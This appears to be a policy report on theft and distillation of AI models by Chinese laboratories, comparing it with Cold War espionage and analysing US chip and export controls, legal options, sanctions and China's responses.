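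A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department said in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that he had acted for the benefit of China. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

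On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one year minus a day in prison, and Ding has appealed. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four investment entities, according to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

There is no public sign that Zhisuan ever built its supercomputer. Ding had little time, since he downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and police arrested him the following March. Plans for Google's chips are also of limited use without a factory that can make them, and American export rules keep Chinese AI companies from ordering such chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer Google uses. It is still worrying that a "feeble" thief took more than 2,000 pages, since a trained spy with a government's help would presumably do better.

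### The Soviet bomb and the Soviet bomber

During the Second World War, Klaus Fuchs and others began giving the Soviet Union detailed information about the American atomic bomb. Fuchs was a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb of 1945.

In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that spies saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building an atomic bomb, and that it could have had one by 1951 or 1952 without them. In 1951, a US congressional committee estimated that the spies had saved at least 18 months. Neither estimate can be tested, so both are informed guesses, but they are fairly close.

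Holloway thinks the supply of uranium affected the speed of the Soviet project more than any secret did. In 1945 Soviet teams found over 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany. Igor Kurchatov, who led the project, thought this had saved about a year, which is roughly the low estimate for the time saved by spying. Soviet physicists also had to understand and check the information they received, partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the police chief in charge, feared that the Americans had planted false information. A government with stolen weights would have a similar worry, since the owner could have planted a hidden trigger in them.

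By 1949 Soviet physicists were also working on a better bomb of their own, but Stalin's officials wanted the first test to succeed and preferred the American design, which they knew worked. The Soviet design, tested in 1951, was lighter and considerably more powerful. Copying the American bomb evidently didn't stop the physicists from improving on it.

The Soviet Union also copied a complete machine, the American B-29 bomber. In 1944 three B-29s landed in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets, and the Soviet Union kept them. Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to make an exact copy. Tupolev's engineers took one aircraft apart and measured every piece, used another for test flights and kept the third for reference.

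Soviet engineers had a working American bomber to copy, but they still had to work out how to make its parts. The thickness of its aluminium skin was specified in fractions of an inch, such as one sixteenth, which is 1.5875 millimetres. Soviet mills rolled metric sheets, so the engineers had to choose a slightly different thickness for each part and recalculate its strength and weight. Hundreds of factories had to learn new materials and instruments. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, about two years after Stalin's order, and the Soviet Union built roughly 850 of them.

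The Tu-4, a copy of the American B-29, gave the Soviet Union a bomber that could carry an atomic bomb, and by building it Soviet industry learned methods that it used in later aircraft. But the B-29 was already ageing. The American B-47 jet bomber first flew only seven months after the Tu-4, and in October 1951 Soviet-built jet fighters shot down so many B-29s over Korea that the Americans stopped flying them by day. By then a fleet of Tu-4s would have been just as vulnerable to American fighters.

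### East German spies and productivity

Individual cases like these can't show what espionage is usually worth. Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson tried to measure it in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), using the records of East Germany's foreign intelligence service. The service had logged each item its informants sent, with keywords describing the subject. Glitz and Meyersson matched more than 150,000 of these items, from 1970 to 1989, to the industries that could have used them.

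They compared this flow with the gap in total factor productivity between West and East Germany. Total factor productivity is the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital, so it rises with better technology and organisation. If espionage helped, the gap should have narrowed more in industries that received more stolen information relative to their size. In simplified form, they estimated

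change in gap = β × (stolen information / output) + other factors

where a negative β means that spying helped East Germany catch up. The other factors included the size of the gap at the start, because industries that are further behind may catch up faster anyway.

"Industrial Espionage and Productivity" estimates that the average productivity gap between West and East Germany at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without the spying. Most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality items. Industries already closer to the West German level benefited more, presumably because their engineers could understand and use what they received. There were also signs that stolen information displaced some of East Germany's own research.

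The results depend on East German statistics, which are a weak measure of productivity because planners set the prices. Spies may also have concentrated on industries that the government was helping in other ways. Glitz and Meyersson still found an effect after testing several alternative explanations, but no method can fully separate the effect of spying from everything else in a planned economy.

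The historian Kristie Macrakis reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Seduced by Secrets* (2008), a book about the same intelligence service. She argued that dependence on stolen technology kept East Germany a step behind, and that secrecy made the material harder to use. For example, East Germany secretly obtained foreign chip designs and equipment, but it unveiled a one-megabit memory chip only in 1988, two years after Japanese companies had begun mass production. In October 1989 its head of planning reported that a smaller 256-kilobit chip cost 534 marks to make, while the world price was 4 to 5 West German marks.

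These views can both be true, because espionage can narrow a gap in many industries by a few percentage points and still fail in the industry where manufacturing is hardest. East Germany remained much poorer than West Germany despite 20 years of very successful spying.

### Why modern weapons are harder to copy

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that copying has become harder since the Soviet Union built the Tu-4. They reject the common view that a country that starts late can catch up cheaply by imitating the leader. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Each component can interfere with others, and the people who solved those problems often can't write down everything they learned.

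Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to match a rival's weapons. Britain's HMS Dreadnought, a new type of battleship, entered service in 1906, and Germany had comparable ships within about three years. China has spent decades trying to match American stealth fighters. Imitation should have been easier for China, which had hackers, foreign suppliers and far more published information than imperial Germany had. Yet its J-20 entered service in 2017, 12 years after the American F-22, and Gilli and Gilli judge it inferior, especially in its engines.

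Two cases can't establish a general rule, and battleships differ from fighters in more than complexity. Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh challenged the argument in the same journal later in 2019. China doesn't need a fighter as good as the F-22 to threaten American forces, since a cheaper missile or a larger number of slightly worse aircraft may be enough. The J-20 has also improved since the article appeared. By the mid-2020s China had well over 200 of them and was fitting them with Chinese-made engines. Complexity seems to have delayed China by a decade or more but not stopped it.

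### Weights as a finished machine and as a blueprint

Stolen weights, like a captured B-29, are a working product that reveals little about how it was made. But Soviet industry needed two years and hundreds of factories to copy the bomber, while anyone can copy a file exactly in a few hours. The complexity that Gilli and Gilli describe is therefore a much weaker barrier, because the American developer has already dealt with it. That complexity still protects the most advanced chips and the machines that make them, which may be even harder to imitate than a stealth fighter.

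Training secrets are more like the atomic plans. The Soviet Union gained a year or two from those plans because it had excellent physicists and was finding enough uranium. China has excellent AI engineers, and Glitz and Meyersson's results suggest that a country so close to the frontier could make good use of stolen methods. But it is short of compute, which plays much the same role as uranium did in the 1940s.

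Unlike Tupolev's captured bomber, a stolen model can help design its successor by writing code and planning experiments. If Anthropic is right about what its models may do in 2027, stealing one would be more like capturing a bomber along with its design team, a much larger prize than anything in these historical cases. The thief would still need chips to run the model and its experiments, and the owner would have the same model and usually more chips.

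Whether ageing matters depends on the task. An atomic bomb with a four-year-old design could still destroy a city, so the Soviet Union's copy kept most of its value when the United States built better ones. The Tu-4 had to get past enemy fighters, so it lost much of its value when those fighters improved. A stolen model that can help design a missile will still be able to do so next year. But one used to break into American networks will face defenders with newer models, who may already have fixed the flaws it would look for.

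## American measures to deny access

Stealing a frontier model's weights is clearly a crime in the United States. Training a model on Claude's answers is much harder to prosecute, and until November 2026 a Chinese laboratory could rent thousands of Nvidia chips in Malaysia without anyone needing a licence. American officials have been trying to close these routes since January 2025. They have produced many accusations and several draft laws, but apart from the 18-day order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the only new restriction with much force is a rule about chips.

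### The control on model weights

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, formally titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Most of it limited chip sales worldwide, but it also introduced a control on exporting the weights of advanced closed models. An American company would have needed a licence to put such weights on a server in most foreign countries. The control exempted published weights and applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released seven months later, was trained with fewer, so the control might not have covered it.

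Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' briefings. That month the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce any of it. The entry for model weights stayed in the regulations until BIS removed it in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

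Losing this control probably makes little difference to China. No American developer wanted to send its closed weights there, thieves would ignore a licence requirement, and distilling a model doesn't require access to its weights. The control would have mattered mostly for data centres in third countries, where a copy might be easier to steal. The Commerce Department also showed with its June order on Anthropic's models that it can restrict a particular model by letter.

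### A memorandum and two bills

On 23 April 2026, three weeks before President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping, his science adviser Michael Kratsios sent federal agency heads memorandum NSTM-4 on distillation. He promised to share intelligence about distillation campaigns with American AI companies and help them develop defences, as Axios reported, and to explore ways to hold the perpetrators accountable. The memorandum named no companies, according to Defense One (2026), and penalised nobody. The main result so far looks like the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, which named six companies and recommended defences.

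Kratsios also wrote that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", in a passage quoted by Asia Times. Less than five months later, the security agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' work. Both claims could be true, but the first suggests that distillation is hardly worth a trade dispute, while the second suggests that it might be.

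The day before the memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act without opposition. The bill would require the government to assess attempts to extract American models' abilities and to publish a list of those responsible, and would give it the power to sanction them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. If Congress doesn't do so before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill. A milder bill from October would have the standards agency NIST write guidance on distillation attacks, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

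One objection to the Theft Act in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site, is that the Act relies too heavily on breaches of a company's terms of service. Those terms are private contracts that differ between companies and change often, so a company such as OpenAI could widen the reach of a federal sanctions law by changing its terms. Critics would prefer a definition that requires both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction.

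The critics also object that the bill requires too little evidence before the government puts a company on the public list. They want a published summary of the evidence for each accusation. The sources that the September advisory listed for DeepSeek's R1 included American models that came out after the last version of R1, and a sanctions list with similar mistakes would be easy to attack.

### The sanctions that didn't follow

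On 21 July, five days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". Fedasiuk quotes him as saying that the government was "finding watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. Bessent may only have meant that the Chinese models write like American ones. If he meant the hidden statistical marks that a developer can put in its model's answers, they would be better evidence for his accusation than anything in the public record, but nobody has published that evidence.

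The government could punish a laboratory in two main ways. The Commerce Department could put it on the Entity List, so that suppliers would need a licence to send it controlled American technology, which they usually don't get. The Treasury could impose blocking sanctions, which are much harsher because they freeze the laboratory's American assets and forbid Americans to do business with it.

Neither had happened by the autumn. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the Commerce Department had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October. Hansen was still asking for such a listing a month later.

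Trade is the most likely reason. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that on 16 November Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi for the third time that year. "We're having a very good relationship with China right now," he said. Trump suggested that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up". China can also hurt the United States by withholding minerals. Just Security points out that the United States has almost no domestic capacity to separate heavy rare earths.

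An Entity List designation may also achieve little. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 for helping to modernise China's armed forces. Since then it has released a series of strong models, including GLM-5.3, and the security agencies say it collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. A listing doesn't stop a company from using a transfer station, and until November it didn't reliably stop companies from renting chips through an intermediary. According to Just Security, listed Chinese companies have also set up new, unlisted subsidiaries within weeks. Washington had a rule against this but suspended it until November 2026 as part of the trade truce. Z.ai might have done even better without the listing, but nobody can measure that.

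### The rule on rented chips

Since November 2023, a company headquartered in China has been unable to get advanced American chips without a licence, even for an office in another country, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reminded exporters in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS had treated renting chips differently, advising in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over the internet was not subject to its rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

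Chinese companies took advantage of the difference. The House Select Committee on the CCP said in an April report that Alibaba was reportedly training its Qwen models in Southeast Asia. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was reportedly deploying about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through a local cloud company.

On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed this gap with a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will supply a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The licence covers the shipment of the chips, so BIS didn't have to declare that renting a computer is an export. A data centre that already has its chips also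 needs a licence before it starts supplying that much computing to Chinese customers. Centres that were already doing so when the rule appeared have until 17 February 2027 to get one.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations a second, times the number of bits in each number it works on. An Nvidia H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it 990 × 16 = 15,840 units. The limit is therefore about 12,000,000 / 15,840, or 758 H100s. ByteDance's reported B200 chips in Malaysia total more than a hundred times the limit, partly because each is over twice as fast as an H100.

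A Chinese laboratory can still do a lot with 750 chips. The table assumes that the chips run at 40% of their top speed, and that training takes about six operations per token for each weight the model uses. The totals for the last two models are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Job | Operations | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning R1 once on its 800,000 examples | 9.5 × 10²⁰ | 1 hour |
| Fine-tuning a model like Kimi K3 on 755 billion tokens, the earlier estimate for Alibaba's answers from Claude | 2.3 × 10²³ | 9 days |
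| Training Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 5 months |
| Training GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 7 years |

Real jobs would take longer, especially for a model as large as K3, which would barely fit on so few chips. Even so, the rule doesn't prevent a laboratory from training on copied answers, though it does make the next large base model hard to train abroad.

A laboratory could try to stay under the limit by renting 700 chips at each of several sites. The sites could not be networked to share work, because BIS counts such data centres together. This would make it hard to train one large model, which requires chips to exchange results constantly. The arrangement would work better for serving customers or for having a model attempt many practice problems in reinforcement learning.

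Data centres that run recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt, which benefits ByteDance. The same sort of chip can recommend videos or train a language model, so inspectors will have to find out what customers are using the chips for. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies don't need these licences if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

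*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council, not BIS, with writing the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent had just accused the Commerce Department of acting too slowly against Megaspeed, so this looks like a victory for the officials who wanted tougher controls.

The market reacted within days. The Business Times reported that Asian data-centre operators were approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand, and that the hourly rent for Nvidia's B300 chip had fallen 7% since the end of October. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, as summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

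The rule is interim, and public comments are open until 19 January 2027. Congress could give it a firmer legal basis. The House has passed a bill that would let BIS control remote access directly, but the Senate has not passed it.

### Is it illegal to copy a model's answers?

A ban on all distillation would also ban a normal part of AI research. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and added that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". Kratsios himself has called the legitimate use of distillation a "vital part" of making open models. A case against a Chinese laboratory therefore has to rest on how it got the model's answers or on what it took.

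In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) finds most of the possible legal grounds for challenging distillation weak. Copyright is the weakest. An AI system can't be an author under American law, so its answers mostly aren't copyrighted, and distillation doesn't copy the developer's software. Patent law doesn't fit either, and the AI companies haven't claimed that it does.

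Breach of contract is the easiest claim to prove, since the big developers' terms all forbid this use of their models' answers. It may also be the least useful, because a laboratory without American assets has little to fear from a lawsuit, and one that buys saved conversations from a data vendor may never have agreed to the terms.

A trade-secret claim would carry heavier penalties, but the owner has to show that it kept the information secret, and anyone with an account can get a model's ordinary answers. The most helpful precedent for such a claim is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which an appeals court let an insurance software company sue a rival for harvesting huge numbers of quotes from its public website. Sokhansanj thinks the ruling doesn't extend to distillation, because the case involved a private database and allegedly copied code.

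Helen Toner, who runs the research centre CSET at Georgetown University, is slightly more open to the idea. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she said that recreating a competitor's training data through distillation could count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means.

The claim would be stronger if a laboratory had extracted a model's hidden reasoning, because the developer does try to keep that secret. Hiding the reasoning may therefore help a company in court as well as making its model harder to copy. Sokhansanj saw no evidence of such extraction in July. Anthropic says Moonshot attempted it, and OpenAI told the House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to "extract reasoning outputs".

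The strongest criminal case is over the fake accounts. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids access to a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court read the law narrowly, and breaking a website's terms is generally not enough to violate it. But someone who opens new accounts under false names after being cut off, or uses stolen API keys, is bypassing a barrier, not just misusing permitted access. An appeals court has upheld convictions of people who entered other people's credentials on a public website to obtain protected records. This describes the transfer stations fairly well. However, the defendants are in China, which won't extradite them.

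Export law does little to stop a rival from obtaining only a model's answers, since BIS has long held that using software on an American server isn't an export. The House committee wants Congress to change this by defining adversarial distillation as a controlled transfer of technology. Its proposed definition covers fraud and bypassing access controls, but breaking the terms of service would be enough, so it could cover a French start-up that trained on answers from its own paid account.

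The Entity List gives the government its strongest legal position and avoids all these questions. To list a company, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it acts against American security or foreign-policy interests. They don't have to show that it broke any law, which is why people who want quick action mostly ask for sanctions rather than trials.

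### Punishing the fraud or the technique

Just Security proposes that the government add penalties in stages. It would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. If they kept copying American models, the president would declare a national emergency over the copying, bar American cloud companies from supplying the three with training compute, and sanction the executives and account resellers involved. The last stage would be full blocking sanctions on the laboratories, with penalties for foreign cloud companies that still served them. At each stage, the government would state what a laboratory could do to have the penalties lifted.

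The argument for sanctions, published in Just Security, is that companies' own defences don't change anyone's incentives. When Anthropic closes an account, the reseller opens another within hours, and the laboratory loses almost nothing. This argument was convincing when it was published, but it has been somewhat less so since the autumn, when better safeguards reportedly slowed Z.ai and Moonshot without any sanctions.

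The resellers would also be difficult to target. The House committee found that one wholesaler, Chatfire, handled more than $1 million of API use a day and supplied over 70 smaller relays. Sanctioning it might disrupt much of the trade for a while. But the software for running relays is free, and people had already copied or modified the two best-known versions about 11,000 times.

Fedasiuk agrees that Washington should impose sanctions on laboratories, but only for fraud on an industrial scale. He thinks a ban on distillation would be unenforceable, because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. Even if American companies could make their models impossible to distil, he argues, this would protect two or three big laboratories and harm every other developer.

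Sokhansanj is more cautious. He would help AI companies share information about fake accounts without breaking competition law, prosecute where the facts allow it, and have CAISI find out how much distillation contributes before Congress takes stronger measures. He notes that DeepSeek had by far the smallest count in Anthropic's February disclosure and still made some of China's best models. His point was reasonable in July, but Anthropic has since accused DeepSeek of a far larger campaign.

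Toner worries that measures against distillation could draw money and attention away from protecting model weights, which are worth far more. The measures will also catch some honest customers.

Supporters of open models fear that the campaign against distillation will extend to open models themselves. In July Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that beat American ones on price. He had an obvious commercial interest, because people who download a model need chips to run it. He resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. The investor Bill Gurley argued in the Washington Post that treating open models as a danger to be licensed and contained would go against the free-market principles behind American innovation.

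Their warning applies much more to bans on Chinese models than to penalties for fraud. If the Commerce Department put Moonshot on the Entity List, American companies could still download Kimi K3. Blocking sanctions, however, would stop Americans from paying Moonshot for anything and might frighten cautious companies away from its free models. A law that treats any breach of the terms of service as theft also risks protecting incumbents, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google write those terms.

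### Why compute matters more than the answers

The rule on rented chips probably harms Chinese laboratories the most, because it's the only measure that takes away something they can't easily replace. Moonshot fears a much longer delay from losing its overseas chips than the safeguards seem to have caused at Z.ai.

Limiting compute also makes copied answers less useful. DeepSeek's experiments with R1's solutions showed that a student model's gains depend heavily on its base model. A laboratory that can't train a better base model will get less from Claude's next answers, however many it collects. It will also struggle more to surpass Claude, because that takes a lot of reinforcement learning, which requires compute. And it will have fewer chips left to run the finished model for customers.

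A shortage of chips makes copying more attractive, because copying takes less computing than reinforcement learning. A laboratory with few chips has more reason to buy answers, so the chip rule is likely to increase the number of fake accounts. The companies' safeguards then matter more, because they make copying harder.

The rule's effect depends on Washington's other decisions about chips. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that sales of some older chips to China would be refused with case-by-case review. These chips include Nvidia's H200, which calculates about as fast as an H100. The House committee cited reports that more than 400,000 H200s could reach China's leading AI companies, over 500 times the new limit on rented computing. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted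 Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have already reached China. At about 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, that would be roughly a million chips.

BIS will also judge the data centres' applications case by case. If it approves most of them by February, Chinese laboratories will keep most of the chips they rent, and the main change will be more paperwork for the data centres.

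## How China and other governments respond to models they cannot rely on

Chinese companies can't count on keeping the American chips they rent or the American models they query, because Washington can restrict both. Companies in allied countries can't count on access either. In June, the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut them off within hours. A government in this position can buy access while it lasts, let its companies copy the rival's models, adopt models that anyone can download, fund its own models, repair its own software, or negotiate. China has tried most of these at once. In October it also proposed export controls on its own AI technology, so Americans could one day need China's permission to get it.

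### China's defence of distillation

In January 2026, eight Chinese government agencies published a policy package on AI in manufacturing, with guidance that supports training, fine-tuning and distilling models. The aim is to spread AI cheaply. A factory that inspects welds doesn't need a model that can also draft contracts, and a small model that has learned one skill from a large one costs less to run. The large model could just as well be a Chinese one, such as Kimi K3, as an American one. The Reuters review that AsiaOne published found that Chinese government documents don't tell companies to distil American models.

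The policy is therefore poor evidence that the government ordered the campaigns against Claude. But even before the policy appeared, Chinese engineers who used answers from American models don't seem to have feared the government. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers published a paper describing how they had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored the results, and trained smaller Qwen models on them.

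In July 2026 officials from the US Commerce Department met Chinese regulators in Chengdu and warned that some collection of American models' answers could amount to theft of intellectual property. According to an American official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments. China conceded little by saying this, because the two governments disagree about what counts as theft, and American law doesn't clearly treat distillation as theft either. Washington might get further by asking China to act against resellers who pay with stolen cards, since card fraud is a crime there too.

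In public the Chinese government was less accommodating. Later that month, after American officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3, the commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" and promised "all necessary measures" against any action that caused real harm, according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026). In September it answered the American security agencies' advisory by calling distillation a neutral method that developers use everywhere, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

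The ministry also accuses Washington of a double standard and said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because the best Chinese models are mostly open-weight. DeepSeek publishes V4 Pro under a licence that allows almost any use, so an American who distils it doesn't need to deceive anyone. Elon Musk's admission that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models supports the charge better.

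The ministry made a similar threat in October, after the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using AI products from Chinese companies. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that the ministry also protested the American sanctions over stolen trade secrets and urged Washington to use the two countries' new dialogue on AI. The ministry did not name a countermeasure in any of these statements. Keeping the threat vague is probably sensible while Washington holds back from sanctioning the laboratories, since China would lose some of its leverage over rare earths by using it early.

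### What the two presidents agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. They discussed AI safeguards in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). In Washington in September, they agreed to set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

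Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their Shenzhen meeting on 19 November that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This was the one substantive agreement reported from the meeting, and it seems to extend the two countries' earlier promise to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons.

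The scope of the new promise is unclear. Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions and operations. The second wording would leave out a great deal. For example, an agent that quietly breaks into a power company's network might not count as a major operation. Bessent also didn't explain how either country would check that the other was keeping its word. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but doesn't explain what they are. Trump also used the trip to oppose global rules on AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

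None of these reports describes any agreement between the US and China on distillation or on access to each other's models. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the remaining disputes. Bessent said the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy was still the H200. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

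### China's draft controls on exporting AI

China has a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to it, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of AI that writes and mutates malicious software, of models trained on the state's most sensitive data, and of high-performance agents built for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. Companies would need a licence to export other technologies, including AI that helps find security flaws.

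According to the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang*, a large model's core technology would need a licence if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion weights, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. Systems that coordinate 60 or more agents at once would also need a licence if they meet targets for speed and consistency.

The Biden administration used the same figure of 10²⁶ operations in its short-lived control on exporting weights. That limit may cover few Chinese models now, since Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking is about 24 times lower. The limit on size matters more, because Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion weights. The ranking is an awkward test, because a model can drop out of the top ten whenever another company releases a better one.

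The exemptions are broad. In its answers to reporters, the commerce ministry explained how it would treat the main ways in which foreigners get Chinese AI:

| What a foreigner wants | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| To use a model through an API, website or app | No licence needed |
| To use weights or methods that are already public | No licence needed |
| To download a restricted model that its developer is about to publish | The developer gets an automatic licence |
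| To use a restricted model that its developer runs in its own cloud abroad | The developer can get an automatic licence |
| To install an unpublished restricted model on the foreigner's own servers | The developer needs an ordinary licence |
| To buy restricted technology, or the company that owns it | The seller needs an ordinary licence |

ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so exporting its weights would require permission. Kimi K3 can spread abroad more easily because anyone can already download it, and the export controls wouldn't apply to the published version.

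The ministry says it wants to prevent criminals or hostile groups from attacking critical systems with AI, but the exemptions cast doubt on that explanation for much of the draft. GLM-5.3 can write working attacks on browsers, and criminals can download it without a licence. The restrictions would do much more to keep Chinese technology and companies under Chinese control than to prevent such attacks.

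A recent case suggests that this was an important motive. Manus, which makes AI agents, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in 2025. That December, the American company Meta announced it would buy Manus for at least $2 billion. The Chinese government blocked the deal in April 2026, and by August Manus was independent again. *Nanfengchuang* describes the draft as partly a response to the case. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or come under foreign control.

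Officials had considered going further by restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, and discussed this with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Industry participants warned that tighter controls would limit the use of Chinese models abroad (TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*). The draft is fairly close to what the industry wanted, at least for models that companies sell by subscription or give away.

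### If the best model were Chinese and closed

Chinese companies publish their best models while they are behind, but they may stop once they are ahead. Free weights bring users and goodwill to a laboratory in second place, while a laboratory with the world's best model could charge for it, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed even though it was not ahead.

If a Chinese laboratory took the lead and kept its weights secret while the October draft was in force, an American company could still query the model, since the controls don't cover APIs. But the Chinese government could end that access as abruptly as the American government cut off Fable 5. American civilian agencies couldn't use the model unless Washington lifted its own October ban.

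The Americans could also distil it, and would probably gain more from this than Chinese laboratories do now, because they have strong base models and far more chips. A Chinese developer would struggle to sue an American laboratory with no business in China. But the US government would have to drop or reinterpret its complaint that such copying is theft, and a Chinese developer could use every defence against distillation that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried.

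Getting the weights would be much harder. An American cloud company would need a Chinese licence to run the model on its own servers, and the Manus case shows what would probably happen if it tried to buy the developer. CAISI could test the model only through the developer's service. Spies could try to steal the weights.

Americans would keep every Chinese model they had already downloaded, but those copies would become outdated. If a lead in chips still mattered by then, the United States could also offer to sell China better chips in return for access. It would have more to bargain with than a country that makes neither the best models nor the best chips.

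### Substitutes for Fable and Mythos

Two Asian companies offered alternatives while the June order was still in force. Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, launched Fugu, which divides work among several existing models and, according to the company, matches Claude Fable 5 on benchmarks. The Beijing company 360 Security launched Tulongfeng, a tool for finding security flaws that it says rivals Mythos. Constantin (2026) describes both in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*.

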